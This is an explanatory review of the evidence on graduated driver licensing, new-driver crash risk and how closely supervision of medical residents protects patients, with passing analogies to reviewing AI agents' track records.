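### Do the benefits last after the restrictions end?

In the 2008 draft, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway compared young adults who had gone through GDL with young adults who had not. The GDL group's risk relative to older drivers was 21% to 24% lower. This held at night for those aged 18 to 20, and by day and night for those aged 18 to 23. The researchers called the analysis preliminary, partly because it left out every crash involving a driver aged 15 to 17.

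Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway dropped the finding of improvement from the published paper. The 2010 version, which appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Health Economics*, concludes that teenagers' driving does not improve after they have been through GDL. Its main finding is still that GDL works by limiting teenage driving. The 2008 draft is therefore not reliable evidence that GDL produces better drivers.

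The 10% to 12% higher rate of fatal crashes at age 18 in Masten's national analysis is also evidence against a lasting improvement in driving, though that estimate is disputed.

Some evidence suggests that GDL improves driving. In the AAA Foundation study by Foss, Masten and Martell, the crash rate of people licensed at 16 fell after GDL. Delayed licensing cannot explain this drop, because the rate is per new driver. But the study did not measure mileage, so new drivers may have crashed less because the night and passenger limits led them to drive less.

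*Graduated driver licensing laws and insurance collision claim frequencies of teenage drivers* covered only licensed, insured teenagers. Laws rated "good" were associated with 20% fewer collision claims among 16-year-olds than laws rated "poor", and with a smaller reduction among older teenagers. The reductions could reflect a lasting benefit, but insured teenagers may also have driven less.

Better evidence of lasting effects comes from narrow rules. In Italy, new drivers may not use high-powered cars for a year. Balia, Brau and Nieddu found in *Depowering Risk* that the rule cut teenagers' chance of causing an accident by 13%, and of causing a fatal one by 28%, mainly because they committed fewer speeding violations. The effect continued after the year ended. In New South Wales, the drop in night-time crashes with several passengers also outlasted the ban that Moore and Morris studied.

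Both results are consistent with teenagers forming safer habits, but there are other possible explanations. An Italian family that bought a small car to comply with the rule may simply have kept it. Even if habits did change, the changes were in speed and passengers, not in skill at spotting hazards or handling a car.

### The jump in risk when supervision ends

Learners have few crashes, but that may not mean they are ready to drive alone. For a study published in 2018, Pnina Gershon and colleagues put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and recorded them from the learner stage through their first year of driving alone. According to *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a release from the US child health institute NICHD, the teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with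 a licence as in their last three months on a learner's permit. They were also four times as likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard.

The study also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads. As learners, the teenagers had crashes and near misses at 1.67 times the adult rate, a difference that could be due to chance. In their first year of unsupervised driving, their rate was 6.5 times the adult rate.

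The study followed the same people throughout, so a selection effect can't explain the jump. It's also implausible that teenagers lost most of their skill within three months of passing a test, so much of the safety of the learner stage must have come from the supervisor, easier trips or both. Gershon told the reporter Lisa Rapaport that even after getting a licence, teenagers drive more safely with a parent in the passenger seat than alone, although the parent is presumably no longer teaching them.

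The teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses did not fall during the first year, and NICHD notes that we would expect a steady decline if they were learning from experience. Larger datasets do show a steady decline. According to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, crash risk usually peaks in the first two or three months and reaches adult levels after 18 months to two years.

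Differences between drivers may explain the flat average. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) describes an earlier study of 42 new drivers over 18 months that found three groups of about equal size. One group had few or no crashes and near misses from the start. Another had many for about six months and then improved quickly. The third had many throughout.

### How a supervisor can hide weaknesses

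Simons-Morton and Ehsani, who both worked on Gershon's study, argue that a supervisor's presence can hide a learner's weaknesses. New drivers learn to steer, brake and stay in their lane in perhaps six hours. Judging other drivers' intentions, staying attentive and resisting distractions take much longer to learn, and supervisors tend to supply these skills themselves.

A parent is co-driving when they tell the teenager when to slow down, point out a pedestrian, turn down the music or forbid the phone. In recordings of practice drives, much of what parents said about driving was co-driving. Only a few parents drew a general lesson from a particular instruction, such as that children can run out from between parked cars in any neighbourhood. Co-driving prevents crashes, but it gives the learner little practice at making those decisions alone.

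Attention is particularly hard to assess with a supervisor in the car, because no responsible adult would let a learner become distracted as a test. In test-track research that Simons-Morton and Ehsani cite, newly licensed teenagers who were given a phone task were more likely than adults to run a red light. They did no better after a year and an average of 3,000 miles of driving alone.

New drivers can also look more careful than they are. In another study, young drivers at first checked their mirrors and signalled more consistently than experienced adults. The researchers thought the novices were following rules by rote, while the adults signalled when another car was there to see it.

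A learner's clean record is therefore weak evidence that the learner can drive safely alone, because it may mainly reflect how good the supervisor is. Simons-Morton and Ehsani suggest that supervisors make late practice as much like independent driving as they safely can, with harder roads and fewer prompts. Under most GDL rules, supervision can end completely on the day a teenager passes the road test. In the NICHD release, Simons-Morton proposes withdrawing it more gradually during the first few months after licensing.

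### Does more practice help?

Legal requirements for practice hours have little clear effect on crashes, but practice itself may still help. In *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk During the First Year*, Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues used recordings of 82 of the Virginia teenagers to see which features of their practice predicted later crashes. They cite Swedish research in which learners who practised for about 120 hours later had 46% fewer crashes than those who practised for about 50. However, the Swedish drivers reported their practice from memory, and those who chose to practise more may already have been more careful.

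In Virginia, the number of hours or miles a teenager practised did not reliably predict crashes. How they practised was more informative:

- **Regular practice** was associated with fewer crashes. Teenagers who spread their driving over more of the learner stage had a 39% lower crash rate in their first year alone.
- **Abrupt manoeuvres**, such as hard braking and sharp turns, were associated with a 19% higher rate.
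- **Early mistakes**, such as losing control of the car during the first ten hours of practice, were associated with a 54% lower rate.

Each figure compares teenagers who differ by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the group. The result for mistakes suggests that learners may benefit from making errors while someone is there to correct them. That would count against treating an error-free learner stage as the ideal. But parents who let a beginner try difficult roads early may also differ from other parents in ways that affect crash risk. The analysis also tested many factors against only 49 crashes, so some of these associations may be due to chance.

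The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) used recordings from two studies, one of which followed learners. It found that teenagers who had practised more as learners later had fewer crashes and near misses. Teenagers who had a car to themselves had more crashes and near misses than those who shared one with their family. The report treats the link with practice as causal, but families that provide many hours of practice probably also supervise their children more closely afterwards.

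### Does driver training reduce crashes?

Training offers a more direct test of whether new drivers can be made safer before they drive alone, because researchers can assign it at random. Simons-Morton and Ehsani conclude that conventional driver education prepares people well for the licence test, but that there is little evidence it reduces crashes. Peck, in the most optimistic review they cite, estimates that it reduces crashes by 0% to 5% over the first six to 12 months of driving.

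The only completed randomised trial of professional driving lessons in the United States took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, with results published in 1983. It found a modest benefit in the first six months but no overall reduction in crashes. A later re-analysis estimated a 13.1% reduction in those six months. Even a short-lived benefit is worth having during that period because it is the most dangerous. The trial predates GDL and mobile phones, and it didn't measure how much people drove. The Ohio comparison in *Licensing examination and crash outcomes postlicensure in young drivers*, by Walshe, Romer and colleagues, can't separate the effect of lessons from that of GDL.

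Training in skid control and other emergency manoeuvres has even less support. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe the evidence as scant and inconsistent, and report a growing concern that such courses make young drivers overconfident. A driver who expects to steer out of a skid may be less careful to avoid one. Simons-Morton and Ehsani present this as a concern, not as a measured increase in crashes.

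Programmes that prepare families for the learner stage look more promising, but their results are mixed. The TeenDrivingPlan is a website that helps parents plan and log varied practice. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that examiners ended a test drive early for poor driving with 5 of the 86 teenagers who used it (6%), compared with 10 of the 65 who didn't (15%). *TeenDrivingPlan effectiveness* attributes the improvement to more varied practice, not more hours.

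Better driving on a test did not clearly lead to fewer crashes. *Can Adolescent Drivers' Motor Vehicle Crash Risk Be Reduced by Pre-Licensure Intervention?* used police records to follow 458 teenagers after they got their licences. Those whose families had used the TeenDrivingPlan had a 20% lower crash risk, but the margin of error runs from 56% lower to 43% higher. The study was too small to show whether the plan reduces crashes.

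The same study had a much more striking result for an on-road assessment with feedback, which was associated with a 53% lower crash risk. According to Newswise, the assessment took place near the end of the learner stage and lasted about an hour. A driver rehabilitation specialist ran it in a car with dual controls. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* (Hafetz, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) explains that the assessor gives minimal guidance, so the teenager has to make the decisions. That could reveal the weaknesses that a parent's co-driving hides, while there is still time to work on them.

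Halving a teenager's crash risk would still be a surprisingly large effect for an hour of driving and a conversation afterwards. Only part of the study used strict random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and large effects in small studies often fail to replicate.

Hafetz and colleagues argue that GDL has succeeded by restricting teenagers' access to risky situations and has not directly made them more competent. They designed a larger trial of a programme called Drivingly, which includes a version of the assessment. The trial randomly assigns 1,200 parent-teenager pairs in Pennsylvania to the programme or to ordinary practice. Parents in the programme get online lessons and two sessions with a coach, and teenagers get online lessons, hazard training and the assessment. The main outcome is crashes reported to the police during the first year of driving alone.

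A copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah lists March 2026 as the end of data collection for that outcome and August 2026 as the expected end of the study. The trial tests all the parts of Drivingly together, so even a large reduction in crashes would not show how much the assessment contributed.

The DRIVER trial, also in Pennsylvania, can compare different kinds of training. It began enrolling learners aged 16 and 17 in August 2024 and plans to assign 333 to each of three groups. One group gets six hours of professional lessons. Another gets a two-hour online course in spotting hazards and staying attentive. The third gets an online course that teaches no driving skills and covers subjects such as vehicle maintenance and seat belts. The researchers expect the hazard course to reduce crash risk more than the lessons do, because it concentrates on the mistakes that cause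 most crashes among new drivers. They expect the lessons to raise pass rates on the licence test more than the hazard course does.

The main measure of safety is how often participants brake hard per 100 miles during their first two months with a licence, as recorded by a phone app. The app also records how much they drive, so the researchers can tell safer driving from less driving, which the DeKalb trial could not do. But hard braking is only a proxy for crashes, and a driver who brakes hard after spotting a hazard late is safer than one who never spots it. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcomes in December 2027.

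## What lets a driver advance, and does it predict safe driving?

Licensing systems use age, months spent at the current stage, logged practice hours, road tests, hazard tests and driving records to decide when to give a new driver more freedom. Drivers who fail tests or break traffic laws crash more often, but the differences are modest, and no criterion now in use separates safe drivers from dangerous ones well.

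| Trigger | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Maturity, very roughly | Differences between people of the same age |
| Months served | Time since the last licence | Whether the driver practised |
| Logged hours | Amount of practice, if the log is honest | How varied or difficult the practice was |
| Road test | Car control and rule-following on one short drive | How the person drives without an examiner |
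| Hazard test | Skill at spotting danger | Whether the driver stays attentive and slows down |
| Clean record | Absence of recorded offences | Offences nobody caught |

### Age, months and practice hours

Comparisons of US states provide good support for a higher minimum age for driving alone. A higher age can reduce crashes by delaying everyone, but it doesn't show which 17-year-olds are ready. The same is true of requiring a minimum number of months before a driver can advance.

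The Ministry of Transport's *Final Regulatory Impact Statement* on New Zealand's reform cites a 2015 review for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies. The review found that 12-month learner periods were consistently safer than six-month ones, provided learners used the time to practise with a supervisor. The US evidence is less consistent.

A longer minimum also changes nothing for people who would have waited anyway. About 72,000 New Zealanders under 25 got a learner licence in 2023, and 62% of them did not get a restricted licence within 12 months.

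The evidence for required practice hours comes mostly from packages of reforms. In 2007 the Australian state of Victoria extended its learner period from six months to 12 and required 120 logged hours. A later evaluation found 19% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury among drivers aged 18 to 23 in their first year of unsupervised driving, but it couldn't show how much of the reduction came from the required hours.

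How learners record their hours may matter too. The Monash University Accident Research Centre evaluated several later changes in Queensland and estimated that an electronic logbook and PrepL, an online course for learners, had the greatest benefits. An electronic logbook may make it harder for parents to invent hours, but families who choose to use one may already be more careful.

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*, found that 28 US states required both professional lessons and supervised practice before granting an intermediate licence, while six required neither.

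Some systems shorten a licensing stage for drivers who take a training course. In British Columbia, Canada, an approved course taken in the learner stage cuts the next stage from 24 months to 18 for drivers under 25, according to *Changes to the Graduated Licensing Program* by ICBC, the public car insurer that also issues the province's licences. This is risky because lessons have at most a small, short-lived effect on crashes, while a shorter stage reliably gives people more freedom sooner. Walshe and colleagues note a similar argument that any early benefit of driver training could disappear if it leads more young people to get a licence earlier.

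### Do road and hazard tests predict crashes?

The best recent data on road tests come from Ohio, where Walshe and colleagues followed 136,643 people under 25 who took their first road test in 2018. The test has two parts, steering around markers and driving on the road. The researchers used police records to track crashes among those who got a licence.

| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in first year with a licence |
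|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 130.5 |

People aged 21 to 24 failed twice as often as 16-year-olds but crashed at almost the same rate, so an age group's failure rate is a poor predictor of its crash rate.

Individual test results were slightly more informative. After adjustment for age, neighbourhood income and time on a learner's permit, each failed attempt was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months and 8% more over the first year. For a group of 1,000 average drivers, an 8% increase would mean about 154 crashes instead of 143. The score on the final, successful test added very little predictive information.

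These figures may understate how dangerous people were on the day they failed, because the crash analysis included only people who eventually passed, and many of them probably practised in between. It excluded the roughly 5% of applicants who did not get a licence during the study.

Each extra month on a permit was associated with a 1% lower crash rate in the first year. If that link is causal, six more months would prevent about 6% of first-year crashes.

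The age pattern is harder to interpret. Ohio required applicants under 18 to complete 24 hours of theory instruction, eight hours of professional lessons and 50 hours of practice, and to hold a permit for at least six months. Older applicants could skip all of this, and only 0.8% of them had completed the training. Walshe and colleagues therefore couldn't compare trained and untrained drivers of the same age. The younger drivers also faced GDL limits after getting their licences, and the study had no data on mileage.

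Income explains part of the difference. Drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 176 crashes per 1,000 in their first year, compared with 98 in the richest tenth. Before adjustment, drivers licensed at 16 had 28% fewer crashes than those licensed at 18. Adjusting for neighbourhood income and education narrowed the gap to 23%, and also adjusting for test results and permit time narrowed it to 19%. Walshe and colleagues think the results favour mandatory training, but people who wait until 18 may be riskier drivers for other reasons, or may drive more.

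Hazard tests look somewhat more promising. The Ministry of Transport cites a 2015 Queensland study by Wetton, Hill and Horswill, in which drivers who failed a video-based hazard test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year. This is useful because it shows how people drove after failing the test.

Even so, if 8% of drivers who pass the hazard test crash within a year, a 25% higher risk means that 10% of those who fail will crash and 90% will not. Requiring drivers to pass the test before they advance would therefore delay many who would have driven safely, although the delay may do some good if they use it to practise. The Monash researchers were also less certain about the effect of changing when Queensland drivers take the test.

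### New Zealand replaces a road test with a clean record

New Zealand has required two practical tests. The restricted licence test takes about an hour, and the full licence test takes about 30 minutes, including the hazard assessment. From 25 January 2027, most drivers will be able to apply for a full licence online instead of taking the second test.

The table compares the old and new rules for drivers under 25, based on *Driver licensing system changes*, a summary from the national transport agency, NZTA. The 60-hour figure comes from SunLive's *Full licence test scrapped for most Kiwis* (2026).

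| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Learner stage | 6 months | 12 months, or 6 with 60 logged hours or an approved course |
| Restricted stage | 18 months, or 12 with an approved course | 12 months, plus 6 for a demerit offence |
| Practical tests | Two | One, including hazard perception |
| Total fees | NZ$362.50 | NZ$282.50 |

The 60 hours are half what NZTA recommends, and learners don't have to include any night driving. A supervisor confirms the hours through an app, or the learner can use a paper logbook. The shortcut returns the learner stage to its old minimum, so learners who use it get no less practice time than under the old rules. In a 2024 briefing, the Ministry of Transport (2026) advised against any shortcut unless the standard period first rose to 12 months.

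The government's main reason is to improve access to licences. About three in ten new drivers progress slowly or get stuck on a learner or restricted licence, often because of cost, lack of a car or test anxiety. Few other countries require a second practical test. British Columbia required one until 19 October 2026, when it too switched to checking the driving record.

The safety case for the full test is weaker. A 2019 evaluation by Schiff Consulting for the Ministry found that fully licensed drivers were 23% less likely to crash than restricted drivers, but officials acknowledge that time spent driving or personality could explain the difference. In 2022 the Ministry recommended keeping the full test, after finding that drivers who didn't progress to a full licence had higher odds of a crash causing death or serious injury. This could be a selection effect, since people who never take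 the test may differ in many ways from those who pass it. The Ministry described the analysis behind its advice as limited.

The best evidence for the new trigger comes from New South Wales, where an evaluation found that a two-year clean record predicted later crashes better than an exit test did. The two together predicted crashes best, which is an argument for keeping both. New Zealand will also require a much shorter record than the one evaluated, at 12 months for drivers under 25 and six months for everyone else. British Columbia's requirement of 24 months for most drivers under 25 is closer to the record evaluated in New South Wales.

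The Australasian College of Road Safety supports moving the hazard test earlier and extending the zero-alcohol limit to all learner and restricted drivers. It objects that the government is removing the full test without adopting enough measures to compensate. It thinks the new learner stage and a fairly short restricted stage, with extra months for offences, fall behind international best practice. It also doubts that the reform will help people whose main obstacle isn't cost.

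The objection about the restricted stage is strong because GDL seems to work mostly by limiting risky driving, and drivers under 25 who would have spent 18 months under those limits will now spend 12. Those who take the full 12 months as learners will at least start driving alone later, but those who log 60 hours will get a full licence six months earlier than they could have under the old rules without a course.

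The New Zealand Automobile Association (AA) has called for at least 60 hours of compulsory practice before the restricted test, The Spinoff reports. The AA's *Youth road deaths call for bolder licence changes* points out that similar countries without a second test require more practice and training from learners. Under the final rules, a learner who waits 12 months doesn't have to log any hours.

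### What counts as a clean record?

A New Zealand driver's demerit record is an incomplete measure of how they drive. The Ministry of Transport notes that speed and other safety cameras don't currently generate demerit points, so a driver caught speeding by a camera keeps a clean record, even though being stopped by police for the same speed could add points. People who drive rarely, or where there are few police, will also find it easier to keep a clean record.

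Points also don't go on the record until the driver pays the fine or police refer an unpaid one to court. A Cabinet paper released by the Ministry of Transport describes two 28-day periods before that referral, so the points can be missing from a driver's record for about eight weeks after an offence.

New Zealand originally planned to restart the restricted stage after any driving offence, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Proposed improvements to New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System*. After consultation, ministers reduced the penalty to six extra months because they worried that drivers would give up on the licensing system. British Columbia still restarts the novice period for serious violations such as excessive speeding or using a phone, according to BC Gov News (2026).

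The record also comes from restricted driving. New Zealand limits night driving and passengers in the restricted stage, so a clean year is weak evidence of how someone will drive at midnight with a car full of friends. Both limits end at once when the driver gets a full licence. The old test, a half-hour drive with an examiner, didn't recreate late-night driving with friends either.

### How little does a clean year show?

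Crashes are rare enough that even dangerous drivers usually get through a year without one. Suppose 20% of new drivers are high-risk, with a 15% chance of crashing each year, and the other 80% have a 5% chance. Out of 1,000 drivers:

1. Of the 200 high-risk drivers, 30 crash and 170 have a clean year.
2. Of the 800 lower-risk drivers, 40 crash and 760 have a clean year.
3. In total, 930 drivers have a clean year, and 170 of them, or 18.3%, are high-risk.

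A year without a crash therefore only lowers the chance that a driver is high-risk from 20% to about 18%. If we promoted everyone without a crash, we would promote 85% of the high-risk drivers. A crash is more informative, because 30 of the 70 drivers who crash, or 43%, are high-risk. But holding back everyone who crashed would delay more lower-risk drivers (40) than high-risk ones (30).

Longer records help slowly. If each driver's risk stays the same, the proportions change as follows:

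| Years without a crash | Chance that the driver is high-risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 18.3% |
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 9.3% |

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent with a short record of tasks completed without a serious failure.

Traffic offences can be a better signal than crashes because they are more common. About 20% of New Zealand's restricted drivers have demerit points. Suppose half of high-risk drivers get points during the restricted stage, compared with one in eight of the others. That would match the 20% overall rate, and only 12.5% of drivers with clean records would be high-risk. A single clean stage would be as informative as five years without a crash. The rates for the two groups are invented, and the benefit depends on how closely offences track crash risk.

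A clean-record rule can also reduce crashes by deterring offences, even if it screens out few dangerous drivers. But someone who slows down to protect their record may speed up again once they have a full licence, which would make the record less useful for predicting how they will drive.

### Northern Ireland requires more before the test

Northern Ireland, by contrast, applies most of its new conditions before people drive alone. Its scheme began on time on 1 October 2026, as Jervis reported in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*. It covers new learners of all ages, so people can't avoid it by waiting until they are older.

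Car learners must wait at least six months before the practical test, unless they receive Carer's Allowance. They must also complete a 14-module training programme (Sterling Insurance, 2026) and record it in a logbook. An instructor or a supervising driver, who may be a parent, signs off each module. The Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026) says the programme is meant to teach learners how human factors affect their driving and to prepare them to drive independently.

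The logbook records more about what a learner has covered than a count of hours does, but its value depends on who signs it. A parent may be too generous, or may not notice how much they helped during practice. The practical test is an independent check. From April 2027 it will include about 20 minutes of independent driving, although the overall standard for passing will not change, according to nidirect, the government's information site.

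After the test, new drivers enter a 24-month restricted period, up from 12. For the first six months, those under 24 can carry no more than one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., with exceptions for close family and for cars with an experienced driver aged 21 or over in the front passenger seat. This passenger limit is similar to the narrow night-time ban that more than halved the crashes it targeted in New South Wales, so there is better evidence for it than for the logbook.

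Nobody can yet say whether the scheme reduces crashes, because car drivers who started learning on its first day can't normally take the practical test until 1 April 2027.

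## Does closer supervision of doctors in training protect patients?

Closer supervision probably protects patients during difficult operations. But randomised trials have not shown that adding supervision makes wards and intensive care units safer when they already have plenty. Most other evidence compares operations residents did alone with those an attending took part in. This comparison is hard to interpret because attendings mostly leave residents alone with cases they already consider safe.

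Researchers can test supervision in randomised trials because hospitals can change how closely attending physicians watch the same residents from week to week.

### Attendings on ward rounds

Residents visit their patients each morning on work rounds and decide what to do that day. Finn explains in *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision* (Physician's Weekly) that more attendings had begun to join these rounds on the assumption that it made patients safer and taught residents more.

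*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports a test of whether closer supervision reduces errors on a general medical ward at a large teaching hospital. Over nine months, 22 attending physicians worked under two arrangements in random order. They directly supervised new admissions under both. Under increased supervision, the attending also joined the residents' rounds on patients admitted earlier. Under standard supervision, the attending skipped those rounds and discussed the patients with the team later in the day.

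The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals for the error rates. Interns are first-year residents.

| Outcome | Standard supervision | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 (85.8 to 133.7) | 91.1 (76.9 to 104.0) |
| Time interns spent speaking on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
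| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

The error rate was 15% lower when the attending joined rounds, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals suggests the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer errors to 11% more. The trial therefore didn't show that joining rounds helps, but it also can't rule out a reduction in errors of about a third, which would be a major benefit.

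The two arrangements were also fairly similar. Residents under standard supervision could call an attending at any time and still had one with them for new admissions. That is when doctors usually settle on a diagnosis and a first treatment plan. The trial therefore provides little evidence about wards with much less supervision. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who reviewed the trial, adds that it took place at a single centre whose programme emphasises resident autonomy. Residents there may have been unusually well prepared to lead rounds on their own.

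The effects on residents were clearer. Interns spoke less when an attending joined the round, although discussion of the established patients averaged 202 minutes under both arrangements. Nobody measured whether speaking less made them worse doctors. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the round. They may have noticed a real improvement that the trial was too small to confirm, or they may have trusted care more when they took part in it.

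Residents do not always mind more contact with attendings. At a public hospital in Los Angeles County, *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compared ordinary teams, with five trainees per attending, to smaller teams with two or three. Residents and attendings on the smaller teams rated the teaching and their time for patients more highly. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ, but the smaller teams treated only 184 patients, too few to detect any but a very large effect on deaths.

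### Overnight attendings in intensive care

Supervision might matter more in intensive care, where a mistake at night can kill a patient before the day team arrives. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) tested overnight staffing by attendings in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*. At the time, about a third of academic intensive care units in the United States and nearly three quarters of units in Europe had attendings on site overnight.

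The trial ran for a year in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, where three residents worked each night. In weeks chosen at random, an attending who specialised in intensive care was also in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the daytime attendings were available by telephone. The patients were very ill, and 18% of the 1,598 in the analysis died in the unit.

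Having an attending on site made no detectable difference. Patients left intensive care at almost the same rate in both groups (rate ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09). The risk of dying in the unit was 7% higher with an attending present, but the confidence interval ran from 10% lower to 28% higher. Results were similar for patients admitted at night, who had the most to gain from having one there.

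This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than the ward trial provides, but a 10% reduction in deaths would still mean nearly two fewer per 100 patients. Kerlin and colleagues designed the trial to detect a change in length of stay, not in deaths.

In the telephone weeks, the unit still expected residents to discuss every new admission and critical event within an hour with an attending or a fellow (a doctor in advanced specialist training). The trial therefore compared supervision in the room with supervision by telephone.

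Kerlin and colleagues cite an earlier observational study that suggests extra cover matters more where there is less to begin with. Having an intensive care specialist on site at night was associated with lower death rates in 22 US units where specialists did not routinely look after patients during the day, but not in 27 units that already had strong daytime cover. The units differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with both trials.

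HCPLive's *Nighttime Intensivists* reports that most residents liked having the attending there at night, and warns against applying the result to units unlike the one in the trial. The contrast with the ward residents makes sense if residents dislike having someone else make their decisions, since an attending nearby at night may feel more like help.

### Operations without an attending at the table

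Surgery offers far more data on residents working with little supervision, but in all the studies below, surgeons chose how closely to supervise rather than being assigned a level at random. Researchers looked back at these cases and tried to compare similar patients.

Much of this research measures supervision by whether the attending "scrubbed in", meaning washed and gowned to take part in the operation. An attending who has not scrubbed in may be watching from a few steps away or elsewhere in the hospital.

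Three large studies asked whether patients fared worse when residents operated without that help:

- Goh, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, followed patients aged 60 and over at 77 hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for four months.
- Kumar, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes*, used ten years of heart surgery records from Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge.
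- Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, used 15 years of records from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

| Study | Residents operating alone | Comparison group | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 3,056 hip-fracture operations, attending not in the room | 8,309 by residents with an attending in the room | Hazard ratio 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) |
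| Kumar and colleagues | 803 heart operations, attending never scrubbed in | 803 matched operations led by attendings | 6 hospital deaths against 12 |
| Oliver and colleagues | 137,749 operations of many kinds, attending not scrubbed in | 137,749 matched operations by residents with an attending's help | Odds ratio 1.03 (0.97 to 1.11) |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, so none of the three studies found that patients were more likely to die when residents operated alone. In the heart study, the gap of six deaths could easily be due to chance, and survival for up to ten years afterward was similar (hazard ratio 1.05, interval 0.80 to 1.37). Strokes, returns to the operating room and kidney failure needing dialysis were about equally common in the two groups.

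Kumar and colleagues are too confident in arguing that their intervals rule out a clinically important difference, since their survival result allows for a death rate 37% higher among the residents' patients. Their emergency comparison had only 20 pairs and could have detected only a very large difference, of about 22 percentage points.

### How case selection hides the value of supervision

In Goh and colleagues' data, patients whose residents operated without an attending in the room had a 39% lower rate of further surgery, a 27% lower rate of chest infections and a 58% lower rate of acute kidney injury than patients whose residents were supervised, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and the type of fracture. The patients in the unsupervised operations were probably healthier in ways the adjustment did not capture, since it is hard to see how an attending's absence could prevent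 kidney injury.

The supervised patients were also sicker by the recorded measures. Before surgery, 74% of them had severe disease or worse on a standard scale, compared with 65% of unsupervised patients. Kidney failure was also more common in the supervised group, at 9.3% compared with 6.1%. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but an attending may decide to stay because of something unrecorded, such as a frail-looking patient, an awkward scan or a resident who has had a bad week.

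The two groups may also have come from hospitals that record complications differently, since the type of operation is missing for 14% of supervised cases and almost none of the unsupervised ones.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that selection probably explains part of their result, and they warn against taking it as proof that all residents can work unsupervised. They still conclude that residents can safely do these operations alone when the cases are well chosen, and the data support this narrower claim.

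The selection effect can make supervision look useless even when it saves lives. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations, with these invented complication rates:

| Type of operation | Number | Complications with the attending | Complications without the attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 300 | 2% | 2% |
| Complex | 700 | 5% | 8% |

The attending lets residents do 200 of the simple operations alone, and takes part in the other 100 and in all 700 complex ones.

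1. The residents working alone have complications in 4 of 200 cases, or 2%. The supervised group has them in 37 of 800, or 4.6%. Supervision appears to be harmful.
2. A careful researcher compares simple operations only with other simple operations. The rate is now 2% in both groups, and supervision appears to make no difference.
3. If the hospital then withdrew the attending from every operation, complications would rise from 41 to 62.

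The comparison in step 2 is correct, but it applies only to simple operations, because no complex operations were done without an attending. A company that let an AI agent skip human review only on easy tasks would get equally misleading figures.

### What if attendings had stayed away from the harder cases?

Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues point out in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon* that the VA research can show what would have happened if attendings had scrubbed in for the cases they left to residents, but not what would have happened if they had stayed out of the cases they joined. A hospital thinking of giving residents more freedom needs to know the latter. Oliver and colleagues matched each operation that a resident did alone to a similar one with an attending, and found that outcomes would have changed little if an attending had scrubbed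 in. Another VA study, by Tonelli and colleagues, used the same approach on about 11,000 pairs of general surgery operations and also found no difference.

Operations with an attending scrubbed in couldn't all be matched to operations without one, because they were nearly six times as common. Kashner and colleagues instead built a statistical model of 862,425 non-emergency operations led by residents between 2004 and 2019. It adjusted for the patient's health, the complexity of the surgery, the resident's year of training and features of the hospital.

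They estimated the harm if attendings had not scrubbed in for the operations they joined. The figures are per 1,000 operations:

| Outcome within 30 days | Actual number | Estimated extra without the attending |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 14.5 | 2.0 (0.04 to 4.3) |
| Patients with complications | 90.5 | 6.5 (1.6 to 11.4) |
| Readmissions | 67.8 | 10.9 (7.0 to 15.1) |

Over 15 years, that would add up to about 13,700 extra deaths across the VA, although the interval runs from 270 to 28,800. The estimate for readmissions is much firmer.

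These results depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the raw data, a larger share of patients died when the attending scrubbed in (1.5%) than when the attending did not (1.2%), and the adjustment reversed the difference. The reversal is plausible because attendings joined more complex operations on somewhat sicker patients. If the adjustment missed some of the extra risk in those cases, the true benefit of supervision would be larger than the estimate.

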